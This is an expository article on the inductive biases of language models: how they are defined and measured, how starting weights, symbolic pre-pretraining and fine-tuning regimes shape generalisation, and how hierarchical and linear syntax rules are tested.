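# Inductive Biases of Language Models in Pretraining, Fine-Tuning and In-Context Learning

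## What an inductive bias is and how it is measured

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because the examples cover only some of the cases it will later face. Engineers first train a language model, a neural network that predicts text, on a very large body of text and often train it further on a smaller set of examples. Users then put more examples or documents into its prompt. None of these steps fully determines how the model will treat inputs unlike those it has already processed. Researchers want to know which of its tendencies on such inputs come from the design of the network, which from the first training run, and which from how the model was later adapted. A developer who wants a model to generalise differently has to know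 which of these to change.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The term does not imply fault or prejudice. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) quotes this definition, then broadens it to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for experiments because it excludes choices that the data already determine.

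### Why the data cannot choose the rule

Gordon and Desjardins illustrate the point with toy blocks. A learner has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table, and it has two examples: a small blue cube, which stays, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. Both examples fit the rule that small blue blocks stay and small red ones do not, but they also fit the rule that cubes stay and spheres do not. The two rules give different predictions for a small blue sphere, which stays according to the colour rule and rolls off according to the shape rule.

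If size, colour and shape have two values each, there are eight possible blocks and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as stable or unstable. The two examples fix two labels, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 labellings that fit perfectly. The small blue sphere stays in 32 of these and rolls off in the other 32. More examples would reduce the number of labellings, but those left would still be evenly split on every block outside the examples. So a learner that makes any prediction about the blue sphere must base it on something other than the examples. The same reasoning underlies the "no-free-lunch" theorems, summarised by Gordon and Desjardins, which state that no learner does better than another when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Real problems are not uniformly distributed. Shape does decide whether a block rolls, so a learner biased towards shape will do well at predicting which blocks roll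 off a table.

Data are ambiguous when two or more candidate rules fit them equally well. Such data are easy to construct for language models. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) labelled positive film reviews "1" and negative restaurant reviews "0". The label could stand for sentiment or topic, and we could never determine which from more examples of the same two kinds.

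### A learner as a map from data to a predictor

To compare learners as different as a prompted model and a retrained one, it helps to ignore their internals at first. Si and colleagues define a learning algorithm ℓ as a map from a dataset D of labelled examples to a classifier f, which assigns a label to any input.

f = ℓ(D)

Two learners have different inductive biases if, given the same ambiguous dataset D, they produce classifiers that disagree on new inputs. Fine-tuning and in-context learning, the two main ways of adapting a language model, both produce a classifier f from D, but they do so differently.

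Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words). It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. It needs this information because the design has no built-in representation of order, as *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer computes how relevant other positions are to each position and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that position's vector. In a model that generates text, the mixture can draw only on the position itself and earlier ones. The feedforward part is a small network that processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the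 last position into a probability for every token that could come next.

The arrangement of these parts is the architecture. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the parts, and a large model has billions of them. An older design, the recurrent network, reads tokens one after another and keeps what came before in a fixed-size memory, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to any earlier token in its input. Two such designs might well learn different rules from the same ambiguous data.

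Pretraining sets the model's weights, starting from random values, using a very large collection of text. At each position the model assigns a probability P to the actual next token, and the training loss is the average of −log P over all positions. The value of −log P is about 0.11 when P is 0.9 and about 2.3 when P is 0.1. An optimiser repeatedly computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the terms above, D is the text collection and f is a next-token predictor.

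Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way from where pretraining stopped, with a smaller dataset of example inputs and outputs. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) writes one step of it in the standard form:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ denotes the weights, L the loss on the new dataset, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The examples are no longer needed after the last step. The classifier f is the network with its updated weights, and its only input is a test item.

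LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a variant of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix at rank 16, a common setting, the added matrices hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in the original. Reinforcement learning also changes weights, but it has the model produce its own outputs and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. For example, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the value of a function and set the reward to minus the distance between the predicted and true values.

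In-context learning changes no weights. Si and colleagues turn a prompt into a classifier by writing each example as a line with the word "Input", the text, the word "Label" and the label. They join sixteen such lines, add the test item in the same format without its label, and give the result to the model. The model computes the probability of "0" and of "1" as the next token, and the more probable one is the prediction f(x). They include the same sixteen examples in the prompt for every test item, because this dataset affects the model's predictions only while it is in the prompt.

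Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is really learning. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that mathematically it is, even though the model does not store the examples and relies on its prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models can learn truly new tasks from a prompt, but also that associations between labels left by pretraining persist whatever the examples show, and that examples near the end of the prompt have more influence. The disagreement does not affect the description of a learner as a map from datasets to predictors. Under that description, any effect of pretraining that the examples cannot override is a strong inductive bias.

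The order of the examples in D is part of the input to the map, because it can change a model's predictions. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers, each with one of two made-up labels. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave the first label to every query, whatever the numbers were. Experimenters either use the same order for all the learners they compare, as Confavreux and colleagues did, or average over several shuffles.

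### Where a bias can come from

The meaning of "other than the training data" depends on which data are in question. When the data are sixteen reviews in a prompt, everything the model learned in pretraining counts as inductive bias. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) notes that inductive bias had usually been associated with types of model, architectures and regularisation (penalties that keep a fit simple), and proposes extending the notion to learning with pretrained models. The extension is worthwhile because pretraining is likely to be the largest single difference between a language model and a network with random weights.

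That leaves three main candidates. The first is the architecture, which makes some functions easier to express than others. The second is pretraining, which sets the weights that fine-tuning starts from and that in-context learning leaves unchanged. The third is the form of adaptation, since a model may learn one rule from examples in its prompt and another from fine-tuning on the same examples. Bencomo and colleagues list other factors that an experimenter has to watch, including the error measure that training minimises, the training algorithm and the data encoding. For a prompted model, the encoding includes the wording of the template and the choice of label words.

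Biases also differ in strength. A *Technical Note* on bias and the stability of learning algorithms adopts an existing distinction between exclusive bias, where a learner never considers certain rules, and preferential bias, where it considers them but favours others. It measures the strength of a preference by the share of the evidence that must support the disfavoured rule before the learner switches to it. At a share of 0.5, the evidence supports both rules equally, and a learner that needs 0.8 to switch has a stronger preference than one that needs 0.6.

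### The disambiguating test

The most direct way to find a preference between two rules is to train or prompt on ambiguous data and then test on items where the rules disagree. With the reviews, those items are positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Call the sentiment rule h₁ and the topic rule h₂. The score is the share of test items on which the predictor agrees with h₁:

h₁-accuracy = (number of test items with f(x) = h₁(x)) / (number of test items)

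Suppose the predictor agrees with h₁ on 90 of 120 test items. Its h₁-accuracy is 90/120 = 0.75. Because there are only two labels and the rules disagree on every item, the predictor agrees with h₂ on the other 30 items, and its h₂-accuracy is 0.25. Some researchers, such as Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, instead report the difference from chance. They subtract 0.5 from the accuracy, which gives a scale from −0.5 to 0.5 and, in this case, a bias of 0.25 towards h₁.

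The test set has to be balanced, with 60 items that h₁ labels 1 and 60 that it labels 0. A predictor that always answers "1" then agrees with h₁ on 60 of the 120 items and scores 0.5, as it should. If the set had 90 items of the first kind and 30 of the second, that predictor would score 0.75, the same as a predictor with a real leaning towards sentiment. Prompted models do tend to favour one label regardless of the input, so Si and colleagues also calibrated the label probabilities to correct for this.

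The score also depends on chance. With 120 independent test items, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.83. This interval covers only the variation from sampling test items. Another draw of training examples, or another random seed in fine-tuning, may give a different predictor, which is why Si and colleagues, even with 1,200 test items, repeated each experiment with three sets of prompt examples.

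A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret than a high or low one. The predictor may be guessing, always giving the same answer, or following a third rule unrelated to either candidate. If the score is an average over several runs, half the runs may be near 1 and half near 0. A predictor that mislabels new ambiguous items has learned neither rule, so it makes sense to check for this first. The test also compares only rules that the experimenter thought of, so a model that scores 0.95 for sentiment over topic may be responding to a few words, such as "great" and "awful", that go along with sentiment in the test set.

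### Other probes

Not every bias takes the form of a choice between two stated rules, and researchers use at least four other measures.

The oldest measure of inductive bias is the number of examples a learner needs. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after its starting weights had been tuned on related tasks. The same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000.

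Agreement in losses measures whether the same items are hard for two learners. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the correlation between the losses of a fine-tuned model and a prompted model on the same strings. It uses correlation because the raw losses come from different weights and prompts and can't be compared directly.

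To measure a bias with a reference prior, the experimenter finds which explicit set of assumptions makes a model's predictions most probable. Akata and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with an adjustable smoothness, and found that the model's predictions were most probable under the roughest setting. They then ran the same analysis on predictions from a smooth Gaussian process. These were also more probable under the rough setting, because it spreads probability more widely. So the measure itself produced part of the apparent preference for roughness.

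Researchers can also compare internal representations, which are the vectors inside the network. Confavreux and colleagues found that after fine-tuning the vectors gathered into two clusters, one for each label, while in-context learning kept more of the differences between inputs. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) also reports very different internal structures for the two methods on a question-answering task. This evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the clusters cause a model to choose any particular rule.

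### Assigning a cause

All of these probes measure the whole pipeline. The predictor depends on the data and on everything else that went into it:

f = ℓ(D; architecture, starting weights, form of adaptation, objective, optimiser)

An h₁-accuracy of 0.75 measures that combination as a whole, so we can't tell from the number alone which component produced it. To identify a source of bias, an experiment must vary that source and hold the others fixed.

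Many natural comparisons do not meet this rule. Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found opposite preferences on some tasks. The versions differed in both their pretraining data and their instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, so we cannot attribute the contrast to either one alone. Confavreux and colleagues came closer to isolating the form of adaptation. They gave the same pretrained model the same examples in the same order, once in the prompt and once through fine-tuning, so a difference between the two results comes from the adaptation. A tendency that both results share could come from the architecture or from pretraining. Separating these requires a design like that of Bencomo and colleagues, who trained several architectures both from random starting weights and from weights tuned in advance.

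It is rarely possible to hold everything else exactly fixed. Fine-tuning requires a learning rate and a number of passes through the data, and in-context learning has neither. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare each method at its best setting, but they searched over the number of passes and not over learning rates, so any gap they find between the methods may depend on the learning rate they used. Few groups can afford to train a large model twice to test one change, so the cleanest evidence about pretraining tends to come from small models.

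Sources of bias may also interact, as Gordon and Desjardins warned in 1995, when few people had studied such interactions. For example, a transformer might score 0.5 for some rule with random weights and 0.9 after pretraining, while a recurrent network scores 0.5 both times. An experimenter who tested only the transformer would credit the 0.9 to pretraining, and one who compared only the two pretrained networks would credit it to the architecture, because each varied only one source. They would have to test both networks before and after pretraining to find that the bias needs both pretraining and the transformer architecture.

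## Whether starting weights can override the architecture

Bencomo and colleagues examined how far well-chosen starting weights can make up for an ill-suited architecture. For each of four architectures, they searched for starting weights that suited a family of tasks, then checked how much the architectures still differed on new tasks.

Besides the transformer, the study included three older designs. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with no built-in assumption about how the inputs relate to one another. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it responds to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. The study covered 430 models, with sixteen combinations of depth and width for each architecture.

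### Learning the starting weights

Meta-learning tunes the starting weights in advance so that a network can learn a new task from few examples. Bencomo and colleagues used a method called Meta-SGD, in which each practice task τ has some training examples and some test examples. The network starts from weights θ and takes one step on the training examples:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

This is the fine-tuning step from the previous section with one change. The single step size η has become a list α with a separate entry for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Meta-SGD then measures the loss of the updated weights θ′ on the task's test examples, and adjusts the starting point to lower the average of that loss over many tasks:

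minimise E_τ [ L_test(θ′) ] over θ and α

The objective depends on how well the model performs after one step from θ, not before it. What the tasks have in common ends up in θ and α, and the step has to supply only what is particular to the new task. Everything in θ and α is therefore inductive bias for that task.

The first test used 16 objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern, with two possible values for each feature. A concept such as "red and small" is true or false of every object, and the network had to infer a new concept from a few labelled objects. The second test was modular arithmetic, where the network had to fit the remainder of x after division by an unknown number m, given noisy values for some x below 100. The third used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network received five drawings of each of 20 characters and had to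 classify new drawings, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05.

The table gives results for inputs shown as images. The networks with random weights took 200 training steps on concepts and characters and 10 on arithmetic, where they soon began to overfit. The meta-learned networks took one step each.

| Architecture | Concepts, 5 examples: accuracy, random → meta-learned | Omniglot: accuracy, random → meta-learned | Remainders for m = 21–40, 20 examples: squared error, random → meta-learned |
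|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.635 → 0.823 | 0.285 → 0.753 | 60.1 → 62.3 |
| Convolutional network | 0.717 → 0.842 | 0.736 → 0.949 | 55.9 → 65.6 |
| LSTM | 0.715 → 0.849 | 0.083 → 0.260 | 57.6 → 89.4 |
| Transformer | 0.716 → 0.858 | 0.119 → 0.896 | 49.5 → 79.6 |

Meta-learned starting weights narrowed the gap between the best and worst architecture on concepts from about 8 points to 3.5. They had a larger effect on the transformer on Omniglot, which barely beat guessing when it started from random weights and was far behind the convolutional network, whose design suits images. With meta-learned weights, the transformer reached 0.896, well above the convolutional network's score from random weights. An architecture that looks unfit for a task may therefore only have had unsuitable starting weights.

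The networks in these comparisons differ in more than their starting weights, because Meta-SGD also learned the step sizes. The meta-learned networks had also been trained on thousands of related tasks, whereas the others had only the examples of the task at hand. The measure is accuracy, which is a weaker test than agreement. Two networks that each label 85% of objects correctly could still disagree on up to 30% of them, and their inductive biases would then differ in the sense of the previous section.

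### Where the architecture still matters

Some differences between architectures remained after meta-learning. The LSTM's accuracy stayed at 0.260 on Omniglot, where it received each image as a sequence of 64 patches. When Bencomo and colleagues restricted meta-learning to ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy on the held-out alphabets fell from 0.896 to 0.554, while the convolutional network's fell only from 0.949 to 0.898. A convolutional network's filters work the same way on any script, so its accuracy depends less on which scripts it was trained on.

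One version of the modular arithmetic task used odd values of m for practice and even values for the test. All the meta-learned networks did fairly well, with squared errors between 0.87 and 2.48 on images with 20 examples, but the transformer's error was almost three times the LSTM's. The other version used m from 1 to 20 for practice and 21 to 40 for the test, and every meta-learned network had an error above 50. The last column of the table shows these errors for images.

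The same column shows that all four did worse than networks with random weights. More examples did not fix this. With all 100 values of x available as strings of bits, the meta-learned LSTM had an error of 112.8, against 21.8 for the randomly initialised one. Its fitted curves still resembled remainders for the small values of m used in its earlier training, even though the examples clearly did not fit that pattern. This bias is strong but wrong for the new task. A single step may also be too little to undo it, and Bencomo and colleagues did not report results for more steps.

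They conclude that architecture constrains a network much less than its starting weights do, except when the network must generalise well beyond the tasks used to set those weights. The evidence supports this for small networks and for tasks from the same family. It does not show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect, because pretraining minimises the loss on text and does not optimise for fast learning on later tasks.

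### Training on symbolic data before text

Meta-learning is hard to apply to language models, since each adjustment of the starting weights would require a long training run. Pre-pretraining, which trains a network briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any text, takes less compute. The architecture and the later text stay the same, so any lasting difference comes from the starting weights.

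Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small, each on a billion tokens of one artificial language and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In the nested language, brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, as in "([])". In the crossing language, every bracket still closes, but pairs may overlap, as in "([)]". They matched the distances between opening and closing brackets, so the two languages differed in structure but not in dependency length. They also used two controls, one made of random tokens and the other of random ten-token blocks that each appeared twice.

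In all three natural languages, the crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, repeated blocks and random tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Letting 1% of the brackets in the nested language cross lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and letting 10% cross lowered it by 9. At least for these transformers, overlapping links were more useful preparation than recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind), which an old claim in linguistics treats as the essential predisposition for learning language.

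Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that the best preparation also depends on the architecture. In their view, a symbolic language should have hierarchical structure like natural language's, and a transformer should be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer sequences. Overlapping brackets meet both conditions. Checking them requires only a running count of open brackets of each type, which transformers can compute. Strict nesting with several bracket types also requires matching each closing bracket to the most recent one still open. A language of strings followed by exact copies has many crossing links but no hierarchy.

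The results fitted this proposal. With a 160-million-parameter model and about 665 million tokens of web text, overlapping brackets lowered the final loss most, and 500 training steps on them were enough. Nested brackets helped somewhat less, and copied strings did not help at any duration. Hu and colleagues also built sequences that matched the overlapping brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples but did not follow their rule. These worked less well than the actual brackets, so the benefit did not come from token statistics alone. In a billion-parameter model, the brackets cut the number of tokens needed to reach the baseline's final loss by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion, and scores on grammar tests also rose.

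Such comparisons depend on the control. Hu and colleagues found that training on random strings first left a model worse off than having no first stage. If this also held for Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's random tokens, part of the advantage they measured for brackets would come from the control harming the model. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found the opposite, a small gain from random numbers. They compared a wider range of first-stage data: sentences from an artificial grammar, cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule), piano music, protein sequences and random numbers. After this first stage, they trained a small transformer on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese.

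Music, the artificial grammars and the simpler automata lowered the loss most. The best of them reached the baseline's final loss with about 60% as many tokens, counting the symbolic ones. The networks that gained most also changed their weights least during the language stage, as one would expect if they had started nearer to a good solution. But a lower loss on text need not mean a different way of generalising. None of the symbolic data reliably improved scores on linguistic benchmarks, and English Wikipedia as first-stage data beat all of it by a wide margin.

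### How long the advantage lasts

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that training first on 164 million tokens from cellular automata improved later language modelling by up to 6%, more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. The automata's update rules came from small random neural networks, which produced a large supply of varied patterns.

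Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment under its original settings and obtained a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then drew the random initial token vectors with a spread of 0.02 instead of 1. Both networks improved, but the one without the symbolic stage improved enough to close the gap. Part of the benefit of the automata apparently came from compensating for badly scaled random weights.

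When Stern and colleagues tuned the random weights for every method, a first stage of training on brackets and automata still helped if only 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. With total computation fixed, including this symbolic stage never gave a lower loss on text than training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The networks forgot most of what they had learned about the symbolic data once text training began. Mixing the symbolic data in throughout prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the loss on text.

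*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on overlapping brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of twelve combinations of model size and text mixture. A first stage of ordinary text of the same length made almost no difference. At 3 billion parameters, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training.

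Stern and colleagues mainly compared losses at equal computation, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared benchmark scores after adding a short extra stage, mostly with one run per setting. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used only one scheme for the random weights, so a better scheme might have reduced their gains, as it did for the automata. The evidence for an early effect in small training runs is therefore much firmer than the evidence for a lasting effect at scale, which is only suggestive.

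Models may also carry over something simpler than a bias towards grammar. Hu and colleagues had found that attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) important for brackets remained important after training on text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between benchmark gains and grammar scores. Benchmark scores improved only with symbolic tasks that made models better at retrieving material from far back in the input.

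Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced one such transfer to an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. They trained models on natural language in the first stage, then reset the tokeniser, the token vectors and the output layer before the second. After 30 million words of the second stage, copying only this circuit into a random network gave about 80% of the full advantage. Replacing the circuit with random weights removed almost all of the advantage, and a hand-built circuit with no information about any language restored all of it. The advantage faded as ordinary networks developed their own induction circuits. Such a head start changes how soon a transformer acquires a mechanism, but not necessarily which generalisation it ends up with.

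### A theory of starting weights in fine-tuning

Stern and colleagues' result shows that even the size of random weights can matter as much as prior training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this for a network simple enough to solve exactly. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input feature x_d by a coefficient β_d and adds up the results. Each coefficient comes from two paths with two layers:

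β_d = w_d⁺ v_d⁺ − w_d⁻ v_d⁻

The w are first-layer weights and the v are second-layer. The network is called diagonal because features never mix. The two paths cancel at the start, so the network can begin with β_d = 0 even though its weights are not zero. Although the output is linear in the inputs, training is not linear in the weights. The gradient for w is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to w, so coefficients built from larger weights change faster.

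Two numbers describe the random starting weights: their absolute scale c and their relative scale λ. If all first-layer weights begin at w₀ and all second-layer weights at v₀, then c = w₀² + v₀² and λ = (w₀² − v₀²)/c. A λ near 1 means the first layer starts with much larger weights than the second, and a λ near −1 means the reverse.

The network first learns a pretraining task perfectly, with coefficients b_d. Anguita and colleagues then reset both first-layer weights of each feature d to their sum, u_d = w_d⁺ + w_d⁻, and all second-layer weights to one fixed value. That value is zero throughout this account, so the network again outputs zero for every input. Only the u_d retain information from pretraining.

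Fine-tuning data usually leave many sets of coefficients that fit perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient training in very small steps ends at the set with the lowest total penalty Σ q(β_d), where

q(β_d) = (s_d/4) · [1 − √(1 + z²) + z · arcsinh z], with z = 2β_d/s_d

s_d = 2u_d² = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²))

This penalty fully describes the inductive bias of fine-tuning. It follows from the starting weights and how training changes them, not from a term added to the loss.

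When β_d is small compared with s_d, the penalty is close to β_d²/(2s_d). Squares penalise large coefficients heavily, so the network spreads its solution over many features and favours those with a large s_d. When β_d is large compared with s_d, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of β_d, and the network concentrates on a few features. Theorists call the first behaviour lazy, because the weights hardly need to move, and the second rich, because they change a great deal. Either can occur with or without a preference for features that pretraining used. This gives four regimes:

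- In the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime, the network reuses pretrained features with little change.
- In the rich, pretraining-independent regime, it looks for a few useful features, whether or not pretraining used them.
- In the lazy, pretraining-independent regime, it spreads the solution over all features and pretraining has no effect.
- In the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, which lies between the extremes, it favours pretrained features and can still select a few of them.

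No choice of starting weights gives the full benefit of both reuse and selection. Anguita and colleagues describe the shape of the penalty by its order, from 1 (proportional to size) to 2 (proportional to size squared), and the dependence on pretraining by a number from 0 (none) to −1 (full). They prove that these two numbers always add up to at least 1, so an order of 1 can't be combined with full dependence on pretraining.

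### An example with two features

Suppose that the pretraining task used only the first feature, so b = (1, 0). Fine-tuning then supplies a single example, x = (1, 2), with target 1. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1 fit it. The network could rely on the old feature alone, with β = (1, 0), or on the new one alone, with β = (0, 0.5), or on any mixture. Minimising the penalty under this constraint gives

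arcsinh(2β₂/s₂) = 2 · arcsinh(2β₁/s₁)

and solving the two equations numerically gives the shares in the table. "Old" and "new" stand for the first and second feature.

| c | λ | u, old and new | Share of the output from the old feature | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.42 and 0.20 | 92% | lazy, pretraining-dependent |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 and 0.014 | 30% | rich, pretraining-dependent |
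| 0.01 | −0.9999 | 0.010 and 0.0014 | 4% | approaching rich, pretraining-independent |
| 100 | 0 | 14.1 and 14.1 | 20% | lazy, pretraining-independent |

The networks in the top two rows start with weights of about 0.1 in one layer and 0.007 in the other, and differ only in which layer has the larger weights. Both output zero before pretraining and learn exactly the same function during it. Yet after fine-tuning on the same example, they output 0.92 and 0.30 for the test input (1, 0), where only the old feature is present.

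The old feature starts fine-tuning with about seven times the weight of the new one, whether λ is 0.99 or −0.99. With λ = 0.99, the old feature's weight is already large, so a small adjustment fits the example before the new feature's weight can catch up. With λ = −0.99, both weights have to grow many times over, and the new feature's weight overtakes the old one's because its input is twice as large, which makes it grow twice as fast. If the two inputs were equal, the old feature would supply 98% of the output at c = 0.01 for any value of λ.

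In the bottom row, the initial weights are so large that pretraining barely changes them. Neither feature then has an advantage when fine-tuning starts, and the network converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, β = (0.2, 0.4).

Which regime generalises best depends on how many of the pretrained features the fine-tuning task uses. Anguita and colleagues calculated the expected error for networks with very many features, and simulations agreed. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime did best when the task used exactly the pretrained features, while a network close to the rich, pretraining-independent regime did best when the task used none of them. The intermediate regime did best when the task needed only a few of them, which is perhaps the most realistic case for a model with broad pretraining.

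### What the theory can show about transformers

The two-feature example shows that two models can behave identically after pretraining and still generalise differently after fine-tuning. Since this can happen in a network with two inputs, there is no reason to assume it can't happen in a transformer. Matching two pretrained models on their loss, or even on all their outputs, does not guarantee that they have the same inductive biases.

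Anguita and colleagues also tested the direction of the effect in larger networks. They pretrained an image network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this with fifty random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. A transformer with one hidden layer, pretrained and fine-tuned on modular arithmetic, also tended to do better when its token vectors started smaller. This resembles Stern and colleagues' finding about the spread of token vectors, but they measured loss on text rather than generalisation after fine-tuning, so the two results may have different causes.

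No one can yet measure b_d for a feature such as "sentiment" or "topic" in a large language model and compute the theory's penalty. In a diagonal network the features are the inputs themselves, whereas a transformer constructs its features in pretraining, and they overlap. Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the tasks shared in their tests on larger networks, so those tests support the general trend more than the division into four regimes.

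The reset before fine-tuning is another difference from language models. In the example, pretraining leaves the old feature's two first-layer weights at about 0.76 and 0.66 when λ is 0.99, and at about 0.75 and −0.65 when λ is −0.99. The weights are nearly the same size in both networks until the reset adds each pair together, giving 1.42 in the first network and 0.10 in the second. Language models normally start fine-tuning with all their pretrained weights unchanged, and their training often stops well before they fit the data perfectly, so the relative scale of their layers could have a weaker or different effect. The diagonal network also has no attention and cannot take examples as part of its input, so the theory does not cover in-context learning.

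## Whether models learn hierarchical or linear rules of syntax

Most experiments on symbolic training measured loss on text, which cannot show what rule a network has learned. Syntax allows a more direct test, because linguists can define two rules that give the same result for most sentences but different results for one rare kind. A hierarchical rule refers to phrases, the groups of words that make up a sentence, while a linear rule refers only to word order.

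The test comes from a debate about how children learn syntax. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite hardly ever hearing sentences that distinguish it from the linear rule. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and some dispute that such sentences are so rare. Experimenters who train a network can avoid that dispute by leaving the sentences out of the training data.

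### Two tasks with two rules each

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used two tasks that many later studies adopted. In question formation, the network must turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "does") to the front. In tense reinflection, it must change a past-tense sentence to the present tense. English past-tense verbs such as "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must use the rest of the sentence to choose between "swims" and "swim".

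| | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | "My walrus does move" → "Does my walrus move?" | "My yak swam" → "My yak swims" |
| Hierarchical rule | Move the main verb's auxiliary | Match each verb to its subject |
| Linear rule | Move the first auxiliary | Match each verb to the nearest noun before it |
| Held-out sentence | "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" | "My zebra by the yaks swam" |
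| Hierarchical answer | "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" | "My zebra by the yaks swims" |
| Linear answer | "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" | "My zebra by the yaks swim" |

The training questions never have a relative clause on the subject, but some have one on the object, such as the question formed from "The newts do see my yak who does fly". These examples exclude a third rule, moving the last auxiliary, because that rule would start the question with "does" instead of "do".

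In half of the training examples, the network only has to copy a sentence, and a marker at the end of the input shows which task to perform. The copied sentences do include relative clauses that modify the subject. If they didn't, a failure on the held-out questions might only mean that the network had never processed a sentence with that structure.

Most networks made small mistakes in the held-out questions, such as swapping similar words or stopping early, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word and left out sentences where both auxiliaries were the same. For tense reinflection, they scored the form of the main verb. On both measures, a network scores 1 if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it follows the linear rule.

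### Recurrent networks and transformers with ordinary training

McCoy and colleagues trained encoder–decoder networks from scratch, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. They compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. GRUs are gated like LSTMs but keep every value in memory between −1 and 1. Each kind was trained without attention, with attention guided by position, and with attention guided by content. The table gives medians over 100 random seeds for some of these networks and for several variants that are given information about phrases or have it built in.

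| Network | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU, attention by position | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, attention by position | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GRU without attention, phrases bracketed in the text | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct phrases | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Tree-structured GRU, the same branching for every sentence | 0.05 | 0.07 |

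On tense reinflection, the first two networks both followed the linear rule on practically every sentence, so testing only question formation would have wrongly suggested that they had a hierarchical bias. Something specific to question formation made them favour the main auxiliary, but McCoy and colleagues could not identify it.

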